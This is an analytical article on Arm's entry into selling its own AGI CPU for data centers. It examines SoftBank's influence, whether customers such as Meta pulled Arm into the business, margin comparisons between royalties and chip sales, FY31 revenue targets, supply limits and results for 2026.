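SoftBank has also been building an AI hardware business. It bought Graphcore, a British designer of AI accelerators, in 2024, and in March 2025 it agreed to buy Ampere for $6.5 billion. Thornton said Ampere had about 1,000 engineers and Graphcore about 500. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Taps Arm CEO for Bigger Role in Masa's Pivot to Chips* (2026) describes Arm's move into chips as part of Son's ambition. Haas also has a job at SoftBank Group International, which includes helping the group's chip and AI companies work together.

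SoftBank also pays Arm to work on its projects. Their agreement for technology licences and design services brought Arm $193 million between April and June 2026, a third of its licence revenue and 15% of its total revenue for the quarter. Arm expected about $200 million in each of the next three quarters, which would make nearly $800 million for the year.

Arm says this work has nothing to do with the AGI CPU. Child told investors it was for accelerated computing for Stargate, the data center venture of SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. Thornton called the AGI CPU "entirely an Arm initiative" and said the engineers at Ampere and Graphcore were working on something completely different. But in February 2025, while SoftBank was negotiating to buy Ampere, Laptop Mag's *Testimony by Arm CEO Rene Haas clashes with a new report* said the purchase was believed to be part of Arm's chip project.

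The AGI CPU's design supports Arm's version. It uses Neoverse cores and an existing Arm subsystem, whereas Ampere's latest processors use cores that Ampere designed. The projects may still have helped each other. Arm's work for SoftBank gives it income and experience in designing complete chips, and some of the customers overlap. OpenAI is a launch customer for the AGI CPU, and Oracle is developing products around it. Arm's statement also covers only who designed this chip. As Arm's chairman and controlling shareholder, Son could encourage it to enter the chip business without lending it any engineers.

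### From cores to chips

Arm took on more of its customers' work in stages. Before 2019 it had no cores designed specifically for data centers. Awad joked that the company used to give a customer that wanted a server processor "a big document and a phone number". The first Neoverse designs gave these customers a core they could use directly.

Compute subsystems came next. Drew Henry, who joined Arm soon after SoftBank bought it, remembers working with Awad on how to help customers build chips faster. They called their idea a "virtual SoC", a system on a chip that existed only as a design. According to Arm's transcript of the investor session, the first customer for a compute subsystem estimated that it had saved 80 person-years of engineering. When Haas presented these subsystems to investors in 2023, the first question was whether Arm would be competing with its customers. He answered that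 customers would buy them if they were useful and ignore them otherwise, and he gives much the same answer about the AGI CPU.

Arm needed different skills to turn a subsystem into a chip. A team that had long worked with foundries on the physical layout of circuits eventually became its silicon group. By early 2023 Arm had also set up a "solutions engineering" team to build advanced prototypes, according to Reuters' *Chipmaker Arm to make its own semiconductor* (2023), which cited the Financial Times. Engadget's *ARM is reportedly building a chip* names the team's leader as Kevork Kechichian, a former Qualcomm executive, and adds that Arm did not plan to sell the prototype. The aim was to show potential customers what Arm's designs could do.

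Arm then hired between 1,000 and 1,500 engineers a year, according to Thornton. Thornton said that a team hired one person at a time needs six to 12 months before it can develop anything new. Arm therefore sometimes buys a small company for its staff and gives them a different project. In November 2025 it agreed to buy DreamBig Semiconductor, which designs networking chiplets, for $265 million. The deal came too late to affect the first AGI CPU much, but networking skills would be useful for later chips that must exchange data quickly with accelerators.

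Arm's spending rose well before it launched its own chip. Haas (2026) reports in *Message from Arm CEO* that research and development spending grew by 42.6% to $1,911 million in FY26, excluding share-based pay and some other costs. He told Thompson that investors had kept asking why Arm was adding so many people, and that the launch was the answer. He also wrote that Arm had already made much of the investment its chip plans required. Some of the spending went into new cores and subsystems, so the increase doesn't show how much Arm spent on the AGI CPU alone.

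### Did customers pull Arm into the business?

Haas told investors that Arm "had been pulled into this business". He told Thompson that Arm and Meta were discussing a compute subsystem around mid-2025 when Meta asked for a complete chip instead. "We entered this because Meta asked us to," he said. Older evidence makes it hard to accept Meta's request as the only reason.

In December 2021, when Haas ran Arm's licensing business, he discussed with another executive how a chip of Arm's own would fare against its customers' chips. If Arm built one, he wrote, "the rest are hosed". Two months later he applied to become chief executive. In his presentation to the board, he proposed on one slide that Arm sell chips or chiplets as well as designs. The board, chaired by Son, gave him the job.

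Qualcomm's lawyers chose these documents to persuade a jury that Arm saw Qualcomm as a competitor, so the documents are not a balanced sample of Arm executives' thinking. Haas told the jury they were long-range speculation of a kind many executives share with colleagues and boards. That defence is reasonable for the chat message but less convincing for the slide, because he was telling the board what he would do with the company if it chose him.

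Arm's actions after his appointment fit the proposal. Work on the advanced prototype began about six months before the reports of April 2023. Child said in March 2026 that Arm had been exploring the chip market for three years, which also puts the start at about 2023. He cited customer demand as one reason, so companies other than Meta may have been asking for chips by then. In May 2024 Son acknowledged that Arm was developing AI chips for release in 2025, according to Silicon UK's *ARM Shares Rise Amid Report Meta Will Purchase Its First Chip*. That may have been a separate accelerator project, since the AGI CPU is a general-purpose processor.

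Haas testified in court in December 2024 that "Qualcomm sells chips, and we don't," which was accurate at the time, and confirmed that Arm didn't build them. He also said Arm was still evaluating its future strategies, according to Reuters' *Arm CEO downplays ambitions to make its own chip in Qualcomm case*. Less than two months later, on 13 February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Arm planned to launch its own chip that year and had secured Meta as one of its first customers. SiliconANGLE's *Arm to build its own chips* (2025) covered the report the same day. Arm, Meta and SoftBank declined to comment to the Financial Times.

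If the report was right, Meta had agreed to buy a chip several months before the talks that Haas describes. The engineering schedule also points to an earlier start. Awad told investors that one customer had gone from receiving a compute subsystem to having working chips in less than 18 months, which he called almost unheard of in the industry. Arm was supplying samples of the AGI CPU by March 2026. If Arm had started in the middle of 2025, it would have taken about nine months, roughly half as long as that customer. Arm knew its own subsystem better than any customer could, but nine months is still a very short time to finish a design, have TSMC manufacture it and test the result.

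Haas may have been giving the date of the final agreement with Meta, which came after work had begun. Meta could also have ordered one version of the chip in early 2025 and a different one a few months later. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Meta would move its ranking and recommendation systems to Neoverse (Brandom, 2025, *Meta partners up with Arm to scale AI efforts*). Whatever the date of the chip deal, Meta had therefore publicly committed to Arm's technology five months before the launch.

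Haas told Thompson that Arm had been "musing" about whether selling chips was the right strategy before Meta asked. That account fits the record better than the claim that customers led Arm into the business. Arm had chosen a chief executive who proposed selling chips and had begun building the teams to make them, so it was ready to agree when Meta asked. Meta probably decided what Arm's first product would be and when it would appear, and it was a large enough buyer to make the project worth the risk.

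## What Arm earns from a licensed chip and from a chip it sells

Arm accepted the risk of competing with its licensees in return for a larger profit on each chip. At the launch, Child gave the example of a hypothetical chip priced at $1,000. If another company makes the chip around a core licensed from Arm, Arm receives about $50. If the company uses a compute subsystem instead, Arm receives about $100. If Arm sells the chip itself, it collects $1,000 and keeps about $500 after manufacturing costs.

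Child counted the royalties from both the core licence and the subsystem as entirely gross profit, which is profit before the costs of research, sales and administration. Arm's gross margin on its own chip is half as high, but the chip earns ten times as much gross profit as the core licence and five times as much as the subsystem.

### The first chips will earn less than $500

The $500 assumes a 50% gross margin, which Arm does not expect from the first generation. In July Arm told analysts to expect a margin in the high 30s or low 40s until March 2028. In November Child estimated about 30% to 40%, according to *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of that month's results call. He expected the margin to reach 50% or more over time, probably with a later version of the chip.

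| $1,000 chip | Arm's revenue | Arm's manufacturing cost | Arm's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core licence, 5% royalty | $50 | none | $50 |
| Compute subsystem, 10% royalty | $100 | none | $100 |
| Arm's chip at a 30% margin | $1,000 | $700 | $300 |
| Arm's chip at a 40% margin | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| Arm's chip at a 50% margin | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

Part of the difference between $400 and $500 goes to an outside design-services firm. Such firms help turn a design into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, and often also order and deliver the finished chips. Arm said in July that it would get to 50% by taking over some of this work, which would probably take a couple of years.

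Only part of that improvement would reach operating profit. Suppose the outside firm receives $100 of the $1,000, and Arm's own engineers can do the same work for $70 per chip. Bringing the work in-house raises Arm's gross profit by $100 per chip, but Arm counts the engineers' pay as research and development, so its operating profit rises by only $30. The saving grows with volume, because Arm pays for the engineering once, while an outside firm may charge for every chip.

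Arm's profit on a chip it sells also depends on its suppliers' prices. At a 40% margin, the $1,000 chip costs $600 to make. If that cost rises by 10% and Arm doesn't raise its price, its profit falls by 15%, to $340. In July Arm was still working out how much of its suppliers' recent price increases to pass on to its customers. On a licensed chip, the licensee would have to absorb the increase, and Arm would earn slightly more if the licensee raised its price.

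### How many lost royalties one sale can cover

Some licensees may respond to Arm's chip by moving products to another architecture, and Arm would then lose the royalties on those products. If Arm's gross margin on the chips it sells is *m* and its royalty rate on licensed chips of the same price is *r*, the gross profit from one sale offsets the royalties lost on *m*/*r* licensed chips. For example, at a price of $1,000, a 40% margin earns Arm $400 per chip sold and a 5% royalty earns it $50 per licensed chip, so one sale offsets the loss of eight licensed chips.

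| Gross margin on Arm's chip | Lost chips covered at a 5% royalty | Lost chips covered at a 10% royalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 3 |
| 40% | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |

These numbers include any licensed chip that Arm's own chip replaces. If a cloud company stops making a processor from a subsystem and buys the AGI CPU instead, Arm gains $400 and loses $100. The remaining $300 would cover the loss of three more subsystem chips. Child told investors that some customers might eventually switch this way and that Arm would earn more from them if they did. That is true at every margin in the table.

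Chips vary in price. If the AGI CPU sold for $2,000 and earned Arm $800, that would equal the royalties on 160 phone chips priced at $100 each, at a rate of 5%, but on fewer than two server chips priced at $5,000 each, at a rate of 10%. Each AGI CPU sale could therefore make up for the lost royalties on many cheap licensed chips but very few expensive ones, and the licensees Arm now competes with most directly make expensive ones.

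Research costs also reduce the number of lost licensed chips that one Arm chip can make up for, because each generation of Arm's own chip needs a layout, prototypes and testing. Arm is targeting an operating margin of just over 30% on its chips in FY31. At that margin, a $1,000 chip would contribute about $300 after these costs, enough to replace the royalties on six licensed chips at the same price with a 5% royalty, or three with a 10% royalty.

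Arm loses more than the formula counts when a licensee leaves altogether, because the licensee stops paying licence fees as well as royalties on all its products, including those that never competed with the AGI CPU. In FY26 Arm received 88 cents in licence and other revenue for every dollar of royalties. If a departing licensee had paid in that proportion, one sale at a 40% margin would make up for about four of its chips at a 5% royalty, instead of eight. SoftBank's large payments raise the 88-cent average, so the number for most licensees is probably between four and eight.

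Such a loss would at least come slowly. According to Child, existing contracts set the rates for 85% of the data center royalties Arm expects over the five years to FY31, and for about 60% of the royalties it expects from all markets in FY31 itself. The contracts do not guarantee how many chips a licensee will ship, but a company that decided to leave today would need years to replace the Arm designs it already uses. Arm could therefore collect much of the profit from its own chips before it lost most of the royalties.

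### The two businesses in FY31

Child forecast that in FY31 Arm would earn about $10 billion of revenue from licences and royalties, which Arm calls its IP business, and about $15 billion from chips. The results below assume both forecasts and apply his margins to them. All are non-GAAP and exclude share-based pay.

| FY31 forecast | IP business | Chips | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
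| Gross margin | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Gross profit | $9.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Research, sales and administration | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Operating profit | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Operating margin | 65% | 30% | 44% |

Arm's gross margin would fall from 98% in FY26 to about 70%, but its operating margin would stay close to FY26's 43%. Chips would bring in 60% of revenue and 41% of operating profit.

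Arm expects most of its earnings growth to come from licensing, the business it puts at risk by selling chips. In SoftBank Group's *Arm Business Briefing Q&A* (2026), Thornton divided the forecast of more than $9 per share into about $6 from the IP business and $3 from chips. Arm earned $1.77 per share in FY26, so it expects licensing to add over $4 and chips to add $3.

In May, Child gave a higher margin for the chips, about 35% in 2031, according to StatementDog's transcript of that month's results call, *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. This would raise the chips' profit to $5.25 billion and the company's operating margin to 47%. He spoke of an operating margin "or EBITDA margin", and EBITDA leaves out depreciation and amortisation, so this figure may not be quite comparable with the earlier one.

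The higher margin on chips, 35%, fits Arm's other forecasts better than the March figure. Arm's non-GAAP operating expenses were about $2.7 billion in FY26, and Child expected them to grow by a mid-teens percentage each year. At 15% a year, they would reach about $5.4 billion in FY31. The March margins imply operating expenses of $6.4 billion that year, while a 35% margin on chips implies about $5.7 billion. The higher margin is also consistent with what Child said in March, when he described both operating margins as minimums.

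It is harder to see how Arm divides its research costs between the two businesses. On the May call, Child said that the compute die, which is in effect the subsystem Arm already licenses, was the most expensive part of the chip to develop. The chip business therefore needed only dozens of extra people. A few dozen engineers cost far less than $3 billion a year, so Arm must either expect a much larger chip organisation by FY31 or be charging the chip business for part of the work on its cores.

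An outside company selling the same chip would have to pay Arm a royalty, which at 10% would be $1.5 billion on $15 billion of chips. If Arm's chip business paid for its subsystem as licensees do, its operating margin would be 20%, unless the $3 billion already includes a similar charge. Arm's total profit would be the same, but more of it would belong to the IP business.

All these margins also leave out a large cost. 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026) reports that Arm's operating margin between July and September 2026 was 44.2% on its non-GAAP figures and 13.9% under GAAP, a gap of $437 million. If the gap stayed at $437 million a quarter, the 44% margin forecast for FY31 would be 37% under GAAP. If it grew as fast as revenue, the GAAP margin would be about 14%, as it is now. Arm plans to increase spending more slowly than revenue, which makes the first result more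 likely, but it has not forecast its GAAP margin.

### Losing 45% of licensing revenue would cancel the gain

The chips would add nothing to Arm's profit if they reduced the IP business's profit by $4.5 billion a year. Arm would still have to develop cores for its remaining licensees and its own chips. If its costs stayed fixed, nearly every dollar of lost revenue would come out of profit, so losing about 45% of the expected $10 billion in IP revenue would cancel the gain from chips. If the margin on chips were 35%, it would take a loss of 52% or 53% of IP revenue to cancel the gain.

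If Arm could cut the IP business's costs in proportion to its revenue, the break-even loss would rise to 69%. Such cuts seem unrealistic, because a core costs about as much to design for five licensees as for ten.

A 45% loss could go unnoticed because it is measured against a forecast. The IP business would still have $5.5 billion of revenue in FY31, more than the $4.9 billion it had in FY26. Licensing could keep growing slowly while the chips contributed nothing overall. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell how much of the missing growth was due to licensees leaving Arm and how much to something else, such as weak phone sales.

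Arm can afford to lose far less licence and royalty revenue in the early years. In November it hoped for up to $2 billion of chip revenue over FY27 and FY28, which would yield $700 million of gross profit at a 35% margin. If licences and royalties continued at their pace of April to September 2026, they would bring in about $10.9 billion over the same two years, and losing a little over 6% of that would cancel the gross profit from chips. Few licensees could move their products elsewhere that quickly. But Arm has already started a business that might offend them, and most of the profit that is supposed to justify it comes after FY28.

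### The risks of owning the chips

Arm has to pay for its own chips whether or not they sell. Suppose it orders 100 chips for $60,000 and plans to sell them for $1,000 each. If it sells all of them, it earns $40,000. If 10 go unsold, it earns $30,000, or a quarter less. If 40 go unsold, it earns nothing.

At the scale planned for FY31, Arm would also have to tie up far more money in inventory. Chips that sell for $15 billion at a 50% margin cost $7.5 billion to make, so holding three months' supply would require almost $1.9 billion. Arm had $3 million of inventory at the end of FY26. New processors come out every year or so, and Arm may have to sell older ones at a discount.

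Arm may also have to pay for capacity before it knows how many chips its customers will take. In July Arm described shortages of wafers, memory, test capacity and substrates, the bases that chips are mounted on. At a 40% margin, supplies for $1 billion of sales cost about $600 million. If Arm had to commit to all of that in advance and the orders fell through, the loss could approach its GAAP operating profit for FY26, which was $695 million. AlphaSense notes that Arm acknowledged AMD's advantages here, including its capacity purchases and established supplier relationships.

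Memory shortages can hurt Arm even when customers want its chip. The AGI CPU needs memory that the server maker or the customer usually buys separately. If customers can't get enough memory, or the price of the whole server rises too far, they may postpone their processor orders. Child told investors in March that memory shortages were a bigger challenge for the chip business than finding customers.

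Defects are another cost. According to StatementDog, Haas told analysts in May that Arm would take care of the low-level software that starts the processor and manage any hardware problems itself. If a $1,000 chip fails under warranty and Arm sends a replacement that costs $600, the replacement cancels the gross profit on one and a half sales. A failure rate of 2% would cost only $12 per chip sold. A design flaw would be far worse, because it could affect every chip of a generation, and customers might stop ordering until Arm had corrected it.

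Large buyers who bargain for discounts can hurt Arm more when it sells its own chip than when it licenses the design. If a licensee cuts the price of a $1,000 chip by 10%, Arm's 5% royalty falls by a tenth, from $50 to $45. If Arm cuts the price of its own $1,000 chip by 10%, its profit falls by a quarter, from $400 to $300.

This exposure depends on how many customers Arm finds. Thornton said that the $15 billion could come from many smaller customers or a few large ones, and that the price per chip depended heavily on volume, according to SoftBank Group. If one buyer accounted for a third of the $15 billion and then left, Arm would lose $2.5 billion of gross profit. If other costs stayed the same, this would reduce the operating profit Arm expects from chips by more than half.

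Investors will at first have little detail on what Arm earns from its own chips, because Arm plans to report chip revenue on a separate line only once it makes up at least 10% of the total, which Child expects in FY28. In November, Arm gave no separate profit figures for the chips, although Thornton has said it will publish enough information for investors to value the two businesses separately.

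### Does the chip business "compound" the IP business?

Child told investors that the chips would not displace the IP business, which may prove true. He also said that chips, royalties and licences "all compound on top of each other". This is a stronger claim, because it implies that selling chips makes the licensing business grow faster.

In its own forecast, Arm assumes that its licensing and chip businesses will neither help nor harm each other. Child expected royalties to grow by 20% a year, from $2.6 billion in FY26 to $6.5 billion in FY31. For royalties and licences together to reach $10 billion, licences would have to grow from $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion, or just under 9% a year, close to the long-term rate that Arm had given for them. Child attributed this growth to higher royalty rates, more cores per chip and larger markets, none of which requires Arm to sell chips. He then added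 $15 billion of chip revenue.

On the May call, Arm's management argued that the AGI CPU would lead programmers to write and optimise more software for Arm, which would benefit its licensees too. The argument is sound, but licensees' chip sales would have to rise a great deal to add much to Arm's royalties. At royalty rates of 5% to 10%, Arm needs $10 billion to $20 billion of additional licensed chip sales to earn another $1 billion.

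A lack of software no longer seems to hold back Arm's licensees in data centers. Thornton said in March that almost all commercially relevant software already ran on Arm, and cited Amazon's statement that over 99% of its 1,000 largest customers used Arm for at least part of their work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already done most of the work needed to get software running on Arm, though the AGI CPU can add to it, mainly for companies that run their own data centers.

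The IP business helps the chips much more clearly, by providing their subsystem and a ready supply of software. Thornton argued that the chips would raise earnings almost from the start, because nearly all the costs of the chip business were already in Arm's accounts. This is true when future earnings are compared with today's, but today's earnings are lower because Arm has been hiring engineers for its chips. A full account of the venture would also have to count that spending.

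Recent results show no sign that Arm's chips have displaced licences. Its revenue rose by 27% between July and September 2026, mostly because of licensing deals (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*). Licence and other revenue grew by 50%. Payments from SoftBank do not explain this growth, which was about 67% without them. However, some customers had brought forward long-term commitments, so part of the increase may be revenue that would otherwise have come in later quarters.

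Licences are the better early indicator because royalties follow years later. Royalties grew by 8% in the same quarter, well below the 20% a year in the forecast, and Arm expected even slower growth in the next quarter. Weak smartphone sales were the main reason, and Arm expects a recovery. If royalties grew by 10% a year instead of 20%, the IP business would fall $2.3 billion short of its target in FY31. That shortfall would offset half the operating profit Arm expects from its chips, even if no licensee left.

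Chip sales could make up for some of that shortfall, since they don't depend on phones. They offer less protection against a fall in data center spending, because customers would buy fewer licensed processors as well as fewer AGI CPUs. Arm's royalties would shrink in the market where it expects them to grow fastest, and it would still have to pay for any chips it had already ordered.

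## Orders, supply and the $15 billion target

Arm aims to sell $15 billion of chips in FY31, about three times its entire revenue in FY26. By early December 2026 it had supplied samples of the AGI CPU, but it does not plan to start commercial deliveries until early 2027. Arm now has to secure manufacturing supply, which its licensees did when it only licensed designs. Customers want more chips than Arm can promise, so its revenue forecasts for the next two years depend mainly on how many it can get made.

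### What Arm has to secure

TSMC makes the AGI CPU's chiplets on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a design. A packaging factory then cuts up the wafer and mounts two chiplets on a substrate, and machines test each processor. Arm needs capacity at every step, and other chip companies compete for the same wafers, substrates and test machines.

Arm can deliver only as many processors as its scarcest input allows. If it had wafers for 500,000 processors, substrates for 400,000 and test capacity for 600,000, it could deliver only 400,000, and it would have paid for wafers it couldn't yet use. On the July results call, Timm Schulze-Melander of Rothschild & Co Redburn asked whether one small missing component could hold up everything else. According to Arm's transcript, Haas said there was no single point of failure and that Arm knew its partners' capabilities well. TSMC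 is still the only foundry Arm has named for the chip.

Memory is a separate problem because the server maker or the customer usually buys it. A server needs at least twelve memory modules per processor to use all twelve of the AGI CPU's memory channels, so 500,000 processors would need at least six million modules.

Arm may also be relying on its outside design-services firm, which it did not name on the July call, to get capacity. If Arm takes over that firm's work, it will have to do more of the bargaining itself.

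In March Eric Hayes, who runs Arm's operations, told investors that Arm had supply "locked up very well" for the start of production, including packaging, substrates and testing, according to Arm's transcript. He said suppliers could easily fit in Arm's orders, which were small for them, and saw Arm as a new route to customers. He said some had spoken to Arm's customers themselves. Haas added that he had told C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, about the project very early, partly to secure supply.

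Suppliers can easily fit in small orders when they have spare capacity, but when they run short, a small new customer has little bargaining power. In July Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked what was stopping Arm from finding supply for just another $1 billion of chips in a market worth $50 billion. Haas answered that many companies were struggling to secure even an extra $50 million, and that CPU makers with their own factories (Intel is the obvious example) couldn't meet demand either.

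Haas made the same point on CNBC in September (Holloway, *Arm CEO*, 2026). His explanation is plausible, since the shortages affect the whole industry, but it is also the most flattering one a company with a new product could give. Outsiders can't see how many firm orders Arm has had to turn away. *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026), a review of the July results by the analyst firm Futurum, treated both supply and Arm's own execution as limits.

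### From samples to revenue

Arm's announcements mix several stages of a sale. Customers first use sample chips to test their servers and software. They may then say how many chips they want, which Arm calls demand or its pipeline. A purchase order turns some of that demand into a contract, and Arm normally earns revenue only when it delivers the chips.

| 2026 | Demand for FY27 and FY28 | Supply | Revenue forecast for FY27 and FY28 |
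|---|---|---|---|
| March | About $1 billion | "Locked up" for the start of production | About $1 billion |
| May | Over $2 billion | Enough for $1 billion | $1 billion |
| July | Over $2 billion, and higher than in May | $1 billion secured, more in progress | $1 billion, with growing confidence in more |
| November | Still growing, with purchase orders from several customers | More added since July | Up to $2 billion |

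Child's original forecast, in March, was $1 billion for FY28 alone. Arm later combined FY27 and FY28, which makes little difference because it expects to deliver chips in only the last quarter of FY27.

Demand doubled within about six weeks of the launch, but Arm did not raise its revenue forecast until November. StatementDog's summary of the May call attributes the unchanged forecast to limited wafer, memory and packaging capacity. Arm's supply statements in March, May and July all covered roughly the same first $1 billion of chips, and the supply for the higher forecast came later.

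At the launch, David Gibson of MST Financial asked how firm the customers' commitments were, including whether they set minimum quantities and fixed prices. Haas replied that Child would not have let him show numbers he wasn't confident in. His answer did not cover what a customer would owe if it changed its mind.

The purchase orders are better evidence. 凤凰网 reports that they come from several customers and extend into calendar 2027. FY28 runs until the end of March 2028, so the orders appear not to cover its last quarter. Arm's forecast of "up to" $2 billion is also a maximum. At about $2,000 per chip, reaching it would take a million processors, or roughly 250,000 in each quarter of FY28. Chip sales would then bring in around $500 million a quarter, compared with the $1,540 million that Arm expects from its whole business between October and December 2026.

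### Has the delivery date slipped?

In March Awad told investors Arm was sampling the chip and would have it in "production by the end of this year". Arm's fiscal year was due to end a week later, so he must have meant calendar 2026. In November Arm said the first commercial deliveries would come in the fourth quarter of FY27 (January to March 2027).

The two dates are consistent if Awad meant that TSMC would be making the chips in volume by December, because the chips would still need packaging and testing before customers received them early in 2027. If he meant that customers would be able to buy production chips by December, the schedule has slipped by up to three months.

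Arm's comments in July were ambiguous about when its chip would ship. Haas said that Arm had delivered "initial product" to multiple customers, presumably samples, while Child said that Arm would start shipping "at the end of this year". Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, took this to mean the end of calendar 2026. But on the same call, Arm gave its expected margin on the chip for "Q4 of this year" and promised more detail before that quarter began. Arm was referring to fiscal quarters, so it probably already expected its first chip revenue between January and March.

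A delay of a few weeks would matter little to customers who plan to use the chip for five years. But it could move revenue from FY27 into FY28, and a longer delay would give AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera more time to win those customers.

### Customers in China

Arm had no Chinese customers to announce at the launch. When Lou Miscioscia of Daiwa Capital Markets asked about China, Haas said the chip suited buyers there for the same reasons as anywhere else. He added that nothing about the chip would cause a problem under the export rules as Arm understood them, and that Arm would follow any changes to the rules. By July, Arm was reporting new demand from several customers in the United States and China. Of these, ByteDance's Volcano Engine has the best-known plans.

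China could help Arm reach $15 billion because some of the world's largest data center operators are there. A new export restriction would probably do less damage in FY28 than in FY31. While Arm is short of chips, it could offer the ones intended for China to customers elsewhere, perhaps after some delay. Arm expects supply to be much less tight by FY31, so a lost customer would be harder to replace.

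### Three years of doubling

To grow from $1 billion in FY28 to $15 billion in FY31, Arm's chip revenue would have to multiply by almost 2.5 every year for three years. Starting from $2 billion, it would have to roughly double each year.

Child described a slower path in March. He expected revenue to reach $1 billion in FY28, "roughly double" the next year, double again, and then perhaps slightly more than double. The table compares doubling every year with the constant annual growth rate needed to reach the target.

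| | FY28 | FY29 | FY30 | FY31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from $1 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Growth needed from $1 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Doubling from $2 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Growth needed from $2 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.0 billion |

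Child's path would therefore have taken revenue to a little over $8 billion in FY31, well short of the $15 billion target. To reach the target from $4 billion in FY30, revenue would have had to almost quadruple in the final year. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have regarded the first $1 billion as a cautious figure. The two forecasts are consistent only if Arm sells close to $2 billion of chips in FY28. Arm began forecasting that amount eight months later. According to Quartr's *Arm Q2 2027 earnings summary*, Arm left the FY31 target at about $15 billion, so the higher FY28 forecast has made the target easier to believe.

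Arm would have to sell 7.5 million processors a year at $2,000 each to reach $15 billion. With 136 cores per chip, that is just over a billion cores. Arm's licensees shipped a combined 500 million Neoverse cores in the nine months before the July call, or about 670 million a year at that pace. Within about three years of its first delivery, Arm would have to ship about 50% more cores a year than all its data center licensees did then.

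Demand for these cores depends on how data centers change. Haas says a gigawatt of data center capacity has 30 million CPU cores today and will need 120 million. If he is right about the increase, a billion cores would equip about 8.5 gigawatts. At today's 30 million, Arm would have to supply every CPU in 34 gigawatts of new or refitted data centers each year.

Arm expects to charge more for later generations, which would reduce the number of chips it needs to sell to reach $15 billion. (In its transcript of the March session, prices rise "by $50, maybe $75, maybe even double", where the first two figures are presumably percentages.) Arm would need to sell five million chips at $3,000 each, or 3.75 million at $4,000. Higher prices would help less with supply than these numbers suggest, because Arm ties them to more cores, and a chip with twice as many cores needs more silicon and usually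 a larger package.

Gary Mobley of StoneX asked in July whether the $15 billion target already allowed for supply problems. Haas said the target was based on Arm's view of supply in March, and that supply had since become an issue in several areas. Child expected the shortage to ease in 2028 and 2029. He cited estimates that wafer capacity would grow by 70% to 100%, and memory capacity by more. But Arm's chip revenue has to grow by 650% between FY28 and FY31, even from the higher starting point, so Arm would need a much larger share of the industry's capacity than it has now. This is possible because its share is so small, but other chip companies will want the new capacity too.

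### Who would buy 7.5 million processors?

The target looks more modest as a share of the market. Sales of $15 billion would be 15% of a $100 billion market for data center CPUs, the size Arm forecast in March, and 7.5% of a $200 billion market, which is closer to more recent forecasts. In the $50 billion market that Arya described, $2 billion of sales would be 4%. From there, Arm would have to almost double its share if the market grew to $200 billion, or almost quadruple it if the market grew only to $100 billion.

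Arm's $100 billion market figure includes processors that cloud companies design for themselves, but its $15 billion target assumes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy none of its chips. If those three companies accounted for a third of the market, Arm would need more than 22% of the rest to reach its target.

Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan raised a similar doubt at the launch. He counted seven companies designing or selling Arm-based data center processors and argued that they already covered the demand Arm was describing. Haas replied that Arm's architecture could take more of the market from x86, especially in companies' own data centers, and that customers such as Cerebras and F5 needed the chip for other purposes.

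The largest cloud companies have less x86 business left for Arm to take. Arm says its architecture's share of servers at the leading hyperscalers rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and it expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. Licensees' processors account for this growth. Arm will have to find most of the AGI CPU's buyers elsewhere, among companies such as Meta and OpenAI, smaller cloud providers, Chinese operators and businesses that run their own servers. By November Arm had also announced that Oracle's cloud would offer the chip, allowing customers to rent it instead of buying servers.

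Arm isn't trying to reach all of these companies. Awad said it would concentrate on the largest users of computing power after the hyperscalers, because supporting many small customers takes too much work. If 15 customers supplied the whole $15 billion, they would have to spend an average of $1 billion each per year. Charles Shi of Needham warned that such large buyers might later design their own processors, as the hyperscalers did. Haas doubted that even the hyperscalers could make every chip for every application, and said there was room for both in-house processors and Arm's. His answer is reasonable for a customer that spends $100 million a year, but one that spends $1 billion would have a strong reason to consider designing its own.

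In July, Arya asked whether a company with only a CPU could compete with Nvidia, Amazon and Google, which all sell or use their own accelerators and often design them together with their CPUs. Haas said that Arm's chip could connect to customers' accelerators, perhaps through NVLink Fusion, an Nvidia program that lets other companies' chips use its fast connection, but he had nothing to announce. Without such a connection, the AGI CPU probably has better prospects in racks of CPUs that run agents' programs than beside Nvidia's accelerators, where Vera has an obvious advantage.

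### The results for July to September 2026

The AGI CPU contributed no commercial sales to Arm's results in 2026. Arm still had to fund it from its older business, which grew unevenly during the year. The table's first-quarter figures come from Converge Digest's *Arm targets AI data centers with AGI CPU strategy*, and the rest come from Arm's July call and 凤凰网.

| 2026 | Revenue | Licences and other | Royalties |
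|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1,490 million (+20%) | $819 million (+29%) | $671 million (+11%) |
| April to June | $1,289 million (+22%) | $574 million (+23%) | $715 million (+22%) |
| July to September | $1,443 million (+27%) | $773 million (+50%) | $670 million (+8%) |

Analysts had expected $1.38 billion of revenue for July to September, according to *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026). Licence revenue was $148 million higher than they expected, while royalties were $51 million lower. Data center royalties doubled, but weak smartphone sales offset much of that growth, and total royalties rose by only about $50 million from a year earlier. If data center royalties were more than $50 million a year earlier, other royalties must have fallen overall.

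Licensees reported shipping over 10 billion Arm-based chips in the quarter, so Arm earned less than seven cents in royalties per chip on average. One AGI CPU at $2,000 would bring in as much revenue as about 30,000 of these chips.

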